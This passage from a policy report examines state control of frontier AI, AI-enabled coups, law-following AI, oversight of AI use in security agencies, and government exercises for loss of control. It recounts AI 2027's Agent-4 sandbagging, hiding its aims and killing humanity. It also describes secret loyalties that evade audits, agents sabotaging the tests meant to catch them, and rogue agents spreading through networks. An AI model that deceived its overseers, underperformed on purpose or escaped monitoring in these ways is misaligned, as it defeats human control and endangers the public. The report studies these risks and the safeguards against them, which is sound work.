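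Events in 2026 have fitted this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The NSA gained a role in testing models, and the administration restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of the largest companies signed a safety accord with President Trump in September. Under the accord, outside evaluators are to work inside the companies' laboratories. A weakness of gradual control, compared with a single project, is that each step can rest on a separate order or contract, so Congress may never vote on the whole arrangement or decide who should inspect it.

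U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

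The department would run classified tests for loss of control, deception and use by enemies, and draw up containment plans. Within 360 days it would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and it would update the recommendation every year. It would also prepare options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people in most fields and might escape human control. The bill lists "potential nationalization" among these options. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

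The companies would still own their models. The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that took part and supplied what officials asked for could release one that did badly. The department would have to invite independent assessors "to the extent feasible". The bill has no rules on how officials must protect the weights or what else they may do with them, although each set the department held would be another copy that spies could steal.

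LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists hearings in a different committee, which may be a mistake. Neither source shows a vote, and the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects them to press for safety rules on frontier models but thinks divided government makes any law uncertain.

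### The case for a state project

The most practical argument for a state-run project is that companies cannot stop foreign spies from stealing a powerful model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security, each based on the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
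|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, making the theft a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

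Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the government's security agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, goes further and says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but the danger is plausible enough to justify much stronger protection.

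The security argument is weaker as a case for a state project, because the government could guard a private data centre and vet its staff without owning the model or choosing what the company builds. Government agencies also lose secrets, as the CIA did when an employee took its hacking tools in 2016. And if the model stayed on sale, Level 5 security would not stop a rival from asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models.

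Supporters of a race argue that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States must build it before China does. Aschenbrenner expected China to start its own formidable AGI effort. No public document shows a secret Chinese project of that kind. The Chinese government's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrated on spreading AI through the economy.

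The House committee found that China was encouraging companies to distribute open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that other countries would come to depend on them, and that state policy and capital supported this. This is very different from a Manhattan Project, though a government that meant to win through a secret superintelligence might still do it with its weaker models. The committee may know more than it published, because its report has a classified annex. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on China's attempt to control AI "from wafer to weights", meaning everything from the chips to the finished models.

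Some people support state control for reasons that have little to do with China. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to let a company's chief executive command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world, when elected governments have long experience of controlling armies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, similarly argues from the left that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. Other proposals for public control are milder. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power company, as a model and describes calls for "golden shares" that would let a government veto a company's decision when public safety was at stake.

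The objection to private power is serious, but nuclear weapons are a poor example of shared control because, as Gibbons points out, the American president alone can order their use. The STELLARWIND surveillance programme also shows that an administration can bypass the courts and most of Congress. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against central political control of AI and notes that people have demanded such control of every major new technology, always in the name of safety or security.

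### Could a race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman answer the military argument by accepting two premises for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They draw three conclusions from these premises.

1. China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival. It would have reason to attack the project, or even start a war, before the United States finished.
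2. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be able to overpower the people who built it. Racing would leave them less time to make sure that they could control it.
3. If the builders did keep control, a few people would have a weapon strong enough to defeat any rival state. Courts, elections and legislatures at home might not restrain them either.

The first danger would come before the project finished, and the other two would follow even if the project won the race. Supporters of a race could reply that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and that coming second would be worse. Katzke and Futerman therefore ask whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

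Four outcomes decide this. Let R be the value to one country of both holding back, T the value of racing alone, P the value of both racing, and S the value of holding back while the other races. Coming second is the worst outcome, so P is greater than S. In a prisoner's dilemma T is also greater than R. Katzke and Futerman think that R is greater than T, because a country racing alone could still lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. This makes it a trust dilemma, in which a country would hold back if it were confident enough that its rival would do the same. By ordinary game theory, the probability of the rival's restraint must exceed

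(P − S) ÷ [(R − T) + (P − S)]

With invented values of 10 for R, 6 for T, 2 for P and 0 for S, restraint is the better choice for each side if it is more than one-third confident that the other will also show restraint. Inspections could raise confidence above that level. But a government that thinks the risk of losing control is small may value T above R, and then no amount of trust would make restraint its best choice. The argument is also weaker if AI gives a country a gradual advantage instead of a decisive one, although the original case for a race is weaker then too.

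In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed the term "mutual assured AI malfunction". It describes a situation in which any state's bid for sole control of AI leads others to sabotage it. A rival could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They thought a Manhattan Project for AI would invite such attacks, since a huge data centre in the desert is hard to hide.

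This threat might discourage a race, but it is less reliable than nuclear deterrence because a government may not know how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence, whereas it can usually tell when a missile has hit it. If progress depended more on better methods than on larger data centres, satellite images would show little of it. A rival that waited might be too late, and one that acted on bad intelligence could start a war over a project years from success. Secrecy would make such a mistake more likely, as the KGB's search for signs of a nuclear attack suggests.

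### One project or several

The United States could also merge its companies' work without racing China. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, considered this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no American competitor to overtake it, so its managers could slow down to fix a safety problem. It would also have fewer sites to protect. But it might frighten China into racing faster, and a thief who got in could take the whole country's best work at once. Hadshar and Davidson thought a single project could either slow or speed up the race, and either strengthen or weaken security.

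Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With several companies, customers can change supplier, employees can move, and each company has a reason to expose another's misconduct. A single project could give its leaders an AI far better than anyone else's and leave few people able to notice how they used it. Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson leaned against merging the companies, but they recommended work on safeguards that would help under either arrangement. Government control does not require a single project, since a state could supervise several competing companies.

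The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared a wider range of models in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Two of them are named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded together, and Intelsat, an international consortium that ran communications satellites. His own proposal would leave AGI to private companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them.

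| Model | Owners | Who would be in charge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Its political leaders and security officials | Other countries get no share and have reason to resist |
| CERN | Member states | Delegates from those states | Governments must agree on a new institution first |
| Intelsat | National investors in a consortium | Members, with more votes for larger investors | The founding country may dominate |
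| Open global investment | Shareholders in private companies | Company boards, under the host country's laws | Rich investors own most of it, and the host government could seize it |

Bostrom thinks wide shareholding would let foreigners benefit peacefully from an American company's success, and so give them less reason to race or attack it. Wide shareholding is also close to how companies already work. But a share of the profits gives little protection against someone who controls a superintelligence. If the host government decided to ignore property rights, foreign shareholders would need some other way to stop it. So his proposal is strongest if the transition to superintelligence is gradual enough for courts and markets to keep working.

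### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a work of fiction published in April 2025, gives the most detailed public account of how a government might learn that a secret model was dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which the Chinese government supports by concentrating the country's AI research in one protected zone.

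"AI 2027" is a fictional scenario in which a company called OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release its newest model, Agent-2. The only people who know what it can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. China steals the model's weights in February. American security agencies then become more involved in the company, but the government does not take it over.

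By September OpenBrain is using Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and works much faster. An older model, Agent-3, helps supervise it. The company's safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been doing badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also show that it often thinks about deceiving people and taking control. The evidence is circumstantial, but the researchers want to stop using Agent-4. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only about two months behind.

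In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns that the model exists and may be working against its makers. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials, who have ten votes between them. No member is independent of both the company and the administration. The government considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

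The story has two endings, depending on whether the committee decides to keep using Agent-4. In one, the members vote six to four to continue, with some quick repairs to the model. The warning signs disappear only because Agent-4 has learned to hide its aims, and it designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve those aims. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials and eventually agrees with its Chinese counterpart on a treaty that both governments believe will keep the peace. The two countries' AI systems merge into one, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

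In the other ending, the committee votes eight to two to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 exchanged thoughts people could not read, forcing them to communicate in English. Investigators catch them lying and shut the model down. The company brings in outside researchers and builds new models whose reasoning people can follow, while the government uses its emergency powers to give the company its competitors' computing power. Humanity survives and grows rich. But a few people on the committee control the most powerful AI in the world, and they keep it under control partly because they happen to choose well.

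In AI 2027, a legislator or independent inspector would have had no official way to see the September memo. Only a leak reveals it to more people, and leaks also drove most changes to American surveillance law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might have helped, since it would let the Energy Department demand material on models that a company has not released. However, its ban on unauthorised use applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, and Agent-4 does most of its damage inside OpenBrain.

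Kokotajlo and his colleagues never claimed that 2027 was certain. His median forecast for AGI was 2028 when they published the story, and some of the others expected it later. In December 2025 their new model put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one had, but in April 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again. These changes affect the date more than the story's account of who would learn of the danger, which depends mainly on how the company and the government share information.

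A physicist who writes as "titotal" criticised the original calculations in June 2025. The forecast used the length of the tasks that AI could complete. In one version, each doubling of this length took 10 per cent less time than the doubling before. If the first takes time D, all the later ones together with it take

D + 0.9D + 0.9²D + … = 10D

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. If the first took six months, task length would become infinite after five years, however short the first tasks were. Titotal argued that this assumption largely determined the result and that the evidence for it was weak. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but said he and his colleagues had other reasons to expect progress to speed up.

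Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the story gave the leading AI extraordinary powers of attack while everyone else's defences hardly improved. If other people also had strong AI, they could detect new diseases sooner, secure their computers and notice attempts to manipulate them. He worried that readers would conclude that the safest course was to help one responsible group get far ahead. If defence can keep up with attack, spreading protective technology widely would be safer than giving a single project such a lead, because the project's leaders or its AI might be dangerous.

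## How control of advanced AI inside a security agency could be abused

Much of the debate about state-run AI projects is about whether the builders could control the AI. If they could, the people in charge would have a workforce that never resigns, hesitates or talks to reporters. Abuse is a particular concern in security agencies, because they have legal powers that no company has and outsiders see little of how they use them.

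### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the central argument that AI could let a very small group seize power or hold on to it. A ruler who wants to use force illegally needs soldiers to carry weapons, technicians to run communications and officials to issue orders, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn somebody. If AI can do their jobs, the ruler no longer needs their consent.

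Spying on a whole population has required many people. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informers to watch East Germany's roughly 16 million people. Much of the employees' time went on listening, reading and filing, work that language models can already do cheaply.

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and several commanders did not carry out their orders. Forethought writes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Other people also helped stop the plan, since troops did enter the parliament building and legislators who had got inside voted to end martial law. But the plan still depended on people who could choose how much effort to put into carrying it out.

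AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with coups staged without AI. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that a few officers can bring down a government if they convince the rest of the army that they have already won. AI would change this if it let a plotter seize power without having to convince the rest of the army.

No country has robots that could replace its infantry, so the argument about physical force concerns the future. Replacement is much further along in office work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. An intelligence agency's work is much more like an AI company's than an infantry battalion's.

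### Loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup easier: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

An organisation could openly set up its AI to obey its head. Commanders have a legitimate reason to want this, since an army cannot function if its equipment does not reliably carry out orders. A president could lawfully install obedient systems through a series of contracts, then give an unlawful order years later. An auditor or junior employee in an ordinary department might notice instructions that put one official's wishes above the law, but in a secret compartment, perhaps only people whom that official had admitted would ever read them.

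Hidden loyalties are harder to find. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. The simplest kind resembles the trojans in the TrojAI programme, in which a chosen trigger sets off one planned action. At the other extreme, the model itself would determine when and how to help the person it secretly serves. It might do no more than give that person's rivals slightly worse advice for years.

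*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. These loyalties escape black-box audits, in which testers question a model without examining its internal workings. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour is concerning in a public product, but it does not prove that anyone planted a loyalty. Kwon and colleagues are fairly hopeful about detection, because a loyalty to particular people gives investigators something specific to look for.

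Secrecy can both reduce and increase this danger. A classified network keeps out most people who might tamper with a model, including most of the company's own staff. But if an agency trains its own version, the company's testers and independent researchers will probably never examine it. A planted loyalty could also spread from one model to the next. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which agents with bad aims influence the training of their successors and sabotage the tests that might catch them. Agents with a planted loyalty could do the same for whomever they serve.

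Exclusive access matters most for skills such as hacking, weapons design, military planning and persuasion. A group that had these skills well before anyone else could attack people who had not had time to prepare, and secrecy directly creates that advantage. Forethought notes that the June 2026 order gives parts of the American government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month is a short lead for a coup, but an agency that improved a model and kept that version classified could have a longer lead, with no release date on which everyone else would catch up.

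A person who uses AI to attempt a coup might not stay in charge. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then easily take over for itself. If so, people worried mainly about loss of control have a selfish reason to care about coups too.

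### How many people it takes to expose an order

The value of having many people involved can be illustrated with an invented number. Suppose that each of n people who know about an unlawful order has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each analyst in an agency has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing an abuse, the chance that at least one of them does is about 95 per cent with 300 analysts and about 10 per cent with ten. It takes 69 analysts to make exposure more likely than not. An agency that replaced 290 of its 300 analysts with AI would therefore make exposure unlikely, even if the ten who remained were as honest as the 290 who left.

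A leader planning something illegal would probably keep the staff least likely to object. Cutting staff would then reduce both the number of people who could object and the chance that each of them would.

The assumption of independence also fails, because people in the same programme hear the same reassurances and fear the same punishments. Suppose that half the time a convincing legal opinion persuades everyone that the order is lawful, so nobody speaks. The other half of the time, each person has a 2 per cent chance of speaking. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of exposure is now

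½ × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

With 300 people, the chance of a leak falls from 95 per cent to about 50, but with ten people it falls only from 10 per cent to 9. Large programmes are therefore less likely to leak than we would expect from the simple formula. People may also stay silent because they expect a colleague to speak, and compartments can limit each person to a piece of the work that looks innocent, though one person's disclosure may encourage others.

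The formula also leaves out how long exposure takes. Hundreds of people knew about STELLARWIND for more than three years before the press reported it. Exposure after three years can end a surveillance programme, but it would come much too late to stop a coup.

An AI model could itself be one of the possible objectors. Suppose the ten remaining people work with a model that has an even chance of refusing the order in a way that others notice. The chance of exposure rises to

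1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5

or about 55 per cent. A thousand copies of that model would be no better than one, however, if they all reacted to the same order in the same way. Three hundred analysts can disagree with each other, whereas somebody who finds the wording that makes one copy comply has found it for all of them.

### From misleading advice to a coup

A coup would be the gravest abuse, but an agency like the NSA is badly placed to carry one out alone because it has no troops. It would be more useful as an accomplice, since it could cut off a rival's communications, read the plans of anyone organising resistance, or break into military systems. Davidson and colleagues' argument is most worrying where the same person controls both an agency's hacking and an automated army.

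Unlawful surveillance requires much less, because the agency already collects the data and may be able to buy more. Forethought wants Congress to close the "data broker loophole", which lets agencies buy commercial records that they might otherwise need a court order to obtain. The number of analysts once limited how much of this material an agency could read. A model could summarise all the messages sent by members of a protest group, and the only unlawful step might be adding their names to the list of people to monitor.

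An agency's chief might also use its tools for his own ends, against the wishes of the elected government. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, partly because politicians feared what was in his files. A director with AI systems working for him alone could compile such files on every legislator who votes on the agency's budget. Giving the president more power to inspect the agency would help against such a director, but would do harm if the president were leading a coup.

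Elected leaders might also depend on the only agency that understands the most capable models, and that agency could mislead them without breaking the law. Its officials might sincerely exaggerate a danger they work on every day, or report only the tests that support a larger budget. Analysts with real evidence of a threat wrote the "scary memos" that kept STELLARWIND going. A model that tends to tell its users what they want to hear would make these distortions worse, which is one reason Forethought wants better tests for flattery in the systems governments use.

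Hadshar now emphasises gradual change of this sort more than sudden coups. Qureshi, who interviewed her in December 2025, reports that she warned a small elite could gain real control over political and economic decisions without any deliberate grab for power. One remedy she favours is giving several branches of government the best AI systems. A congressional committee with its own model and cleared staff could at least check an agency's reasoning. A whistleblower would help less, because there might be no unlawful order to report.

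### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The best-developed proposal is to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build agents that obey the law whoever is instructing them, rather than "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes for the people they serve. Under this proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them a person's rights. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that a government should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with public power. Soldiers already have a similar duty to refuse plainly criminal orders.

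Secrecy makes it difficult for an AI model to follow the law, because in a classified programme the government's interpretation of the law may itself be secret. A model that deferred to official opinions would have accepted John Yoo's defence of STELLARWIND. A model that read the surveillance statute for itself might have noticed the provision on wartime wiretaps that Yoo left out, but few governments would agree to buy a model that overruled their lawyers.

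Whether a model refuses an unlawful request depends partly on the information it has. An operator could divide an unlawful project into requests that each look lawful, such as finding phones that often travel together. Compartmentation, which limits each person to the information their task requires, makes this division more likely even when nobody intends to deceive. The operator might also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and a published test of the company's original version would not reveal the change.

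In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the law could give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, but she doubts that developers can make the agents keep obeying the law. Experiments have found capable models deceiving people and ignoring prohibitions, so a model might comply when its situation resembles a test and break the law later. She proposes tests to catch this behaviour and monitoring after deployment. In a secret programme, the agency would have to do the monitoring itself or admit an outsider to do it.

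Even an AI that reliably obeyed the law could help a leader undermine a constitution, because the leader could do so through measures that are each lawful, such as emergency decrees and dismissals. Forethought suggests, as a minimum, requiring models not to help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this would be hard to assess. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, recorded in LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. For a security agency, the most useful version of the requirement to follow the law would probably cover only acts that almost any lawyer would recognise as criminal, such as arresting legislators to stop a vote.

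### Checks that people would operate

A system could require several people to approve a dangerous action or a change to the model's training. Forethought suggests this for autonomous weapons, along with a limit on how much automated force any one person can command. Classification does not prevent this, because all the approvers can have clearances. But if they all work for the same president, they may not judge independently. A judge or a legislator among them would be more independent, but would need enough expert help to know when to refuse. Any copies of a model held by Congress or the courts would also need guarding.

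A log of AI use can contain every instruction and every step the model took, whereas an office conversation leaves no record. Forethought proposes requiring comprehensive logs of government use, making them federal records, and having software send suspicious cases to a court or a congressional committee. Under many present contracts the supplier keeps no data, so the agency would have the only copy. This protects secrets from the supplier's employees, but it also leaves the supplier unable to provide logs as evidence of abuse.

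Someone then has to read the logs. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of those. People therefore read at most about one in a million of the 50 million to 100 million transcripts produced each week. A court with a small staff would have to rely on AI monitors too. If the court used the same model as the agency, the monitor might share the loyalty it was meant to detect.

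A full log of an intelligence agency's questions would also be valuable to a foreign spy, since it would show everything the agency wanted to know. Overseers could examine it inside the agency's buildings, but the CIA's search of the Senate committee's computers shows the risk of using machines that the inspected agency controls. It would be safer for the court or committee to run the machines itself. Forethought also wants the Government Accountability Office to have more capacity for such audits.

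**Published rules.** AI companies publish documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. Governments could do the same for the models they use. A rule that a model must not help rig an election, for example, can be published without revealing anything about a classified operation. Kwon and colleagues point out that publicity and market pressure can counter a loyalty openly written into such a document, but not a hidden one. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes that companies with government contracts also report which safeguards each contract includes and which it waives. Outsiders could then see which safeguards were promised, though only an inspector with security clearance could test whether the classified version of the model complied.

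Forethought wants to make it easier for whistleblowers in national security jobs to speak to Congress. The existing route through an inspector general can take three weeks before a complaint reaches the committees. That is quick enough for a surveillance programme but too slow for an event like South Korea's martial law, which lasted about six hours. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, recall that a civil servant's disclosure about withheld military aid to Ukraine led to President Trump's first impeachment. The acting director of national intelligence initially held back even that complaint, on Justice Department advice. Better legal protection would make each person more likely to speak, but it could not make up for an office having hardly any people left to report abuse.

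### Would companies be safer guardians?

An AI company could keep some control over how an agency uses its model by setting limits in the contract or in the model's training. During its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* defends such limits as essential while the law provides no meaningful check. This is a fair argument for using them as a stopgap, but a competitor can accept terms that one company has refused, and a company that needs the money can change its mind.

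Companies are also less accountable than governments in important ways. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and freedom-of-information law does not cover a company's internal messages. When a model refuses a task on its company's instructions, the company gains power over public policy, whether or not its judgement is good. The New York Times' *The AI laden future we feared is already here*, a column critical of the administration, tries to present the best case for both sides. It notes that Claude, unlike a tank, can refuse tasks, and that its refusals extend beyond any short list of prohibited uses. An official might reasonably object that nobody elected the people who decide when the model refuses.

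Goodwin and Salem also worry about dependence. Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Claude into products that federal agencies use, so an agency may rely on Anthropic without having a contract with it. They also object that procurement is becoming a way to make policy. A department normally has to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments on it. A contract can settle how the department uses AI without either step, and its terms may be secret.

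Goodwin and Salem want the government to build more of its own AI, using permanent civil servants. That would reduce AI companies' power over the state, but it would also remove an outside party that might object. The public would have the least protection if one agency built, tested and used a model that neither Congress nor a court could inspect. The civil servants might object, as Goodwin and Salem hope, if enough of them remained and the agency's chief could not easily dismiss them.

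In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) trust neither side and want to renovate democratic institutions instead. A company cannot lawfully arrest its critics or tap their phones, so an agency is the more immediate danger to someone who opposes the government. A company, however, trains the model, which gives its leaders or staff the best opportunity to plant a hidden loyalty in every copy, including those the army uses. A government therefore has good reason to inspect the companies. The public also has good reason to want the companies' limits written into law, so that neither a contractor nor a cabinet secretary could quietly change them.

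Others object that spreading control widely is also dangerous, because criminals could misuse a strong model that anyone can obtain, and rival developers might race and neglect safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor dispersed access is automatically safe, and that anyone predicting disaster from either should explain why the available ways of correcting mistakes would fail. The objection applies most strongly to unrestricted release. Letting a judge, an auditor and a congressional committee examine an agency's model does not give criminals access to it and need not start a race, although it adds people who could leak or be deceived.

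Some of these checks could also slow the government's adoption of AI, as Forethought accepts. It favours safeguards that would not leave a democracy much weaker than its foreign rivals, and it thinks Congress could add them to the yearly defence and intelligence bills, which is easier than passing a new law. The incoming Democratic majorities will have a partisan reason to look closely at what a Republican administration does with AI. A Congress controlled by the president's own party would have had less incentive to do so, although oversight would have been just as necessary.

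## Government plans and exercises for an AI out of control, 2024 to 2026

Safeguards against abuse are of little use once nobody controls the AI. From 2024, researchers studied how the American government would respond to such a loss of control, and in 2025 serving and former officials rehearsed a response. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations. They did far less damage than the fictional agents in the exercises, but governments learned of the break-ins late, mostly from the companies whose agents had carried them out.

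### Rehearsing the emergency

In the spring of 2025 RAND began running a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 players in all. Seventeen were serving or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

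The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, so the players could only guess at the agents' goals.

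In every run, the players' choices depended on who had launched the attack. They treated an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The government could not do both, and a wrong guess might have started a war with the country whose help it needed. The players found some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

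They also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines, but did not know which ones these were or whether the government could do it. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither settled the question. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be a threat, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Many players pointed out that most of the people able to analyse a rogue model worked for AI companies.

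A game like this can reveal what officials would want to know in a crisis, and which tools they would want but not have. It can't show how likely the crisis is or whether a response would work, because the designers decide what happens next. All four groups thought cooperation with China would be vital, but the designers had just told them that the AI had spread across the world. Four runs are also very few. Even if only half of all such groups would reach a particular conclusion, all four would reach it about one time in 16. Smith and colleagues want many more runs before they judge which policies are best. RAND's centre has now run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

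Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible futures of AI, provides a longer record. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Races to build advanced AI repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players also found it hard to reconcile the interests of companies with those of governments. A pattern that recurs over 43 games is unlikely to be due to luck, but it could result from the rules, which determine how much a race or a treaty can achieve.

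### Plans on paper

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the American government's ability to detect and respond to urgent threats from AI, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies still had no common definition of loss of control and did not agree on its warning signs. Detection depended on tests before release and on developers monitoring their own models, with little independent checking. The companies' safety policies set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

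A RAND study recommended that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents, and that they protect employees who raise the alarm. It also recommended that developers rehearse their emergency procedures. According to the study, containment might fail if an AI gained control of large resources before anyone noticed.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This suggests that officials take the danger seriously, but not that they have a workable response.

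### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Some players in the RAND exercise wanted to strike back at the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer (2025) examined the most extreme responses in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that an AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. He then considered three ways the United States might respond quickly, globally and without waiting for other countries.

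The first was to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulses would damage the electronics and power supplies the AI needed. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it, and the buildings of large computing centres may shield the equipment inside. The pulses would also cripple power grids and communications that people needed to survive and keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might take the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

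The second option, shutting down the internet, could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the network has so many alternative routes across so many countries that a complete shutdown would probably fail. Even a partial one would interrupt essential services. A shutdown could also hamper the people responding, as disconnecting computers did during the Morris worm of 1988.

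The third option was to release a specialised AI to hinder the rogue one or hunt it down. This might do less collateral damage, but it is speculative, and people could lose control of the second AI as well.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools would probably not be reliable or effective, that countries needed to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention mattered most. His pessimism applies to an AI that is already almost everywhere, and he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be a more natural response to anything like the incidents of 2026.

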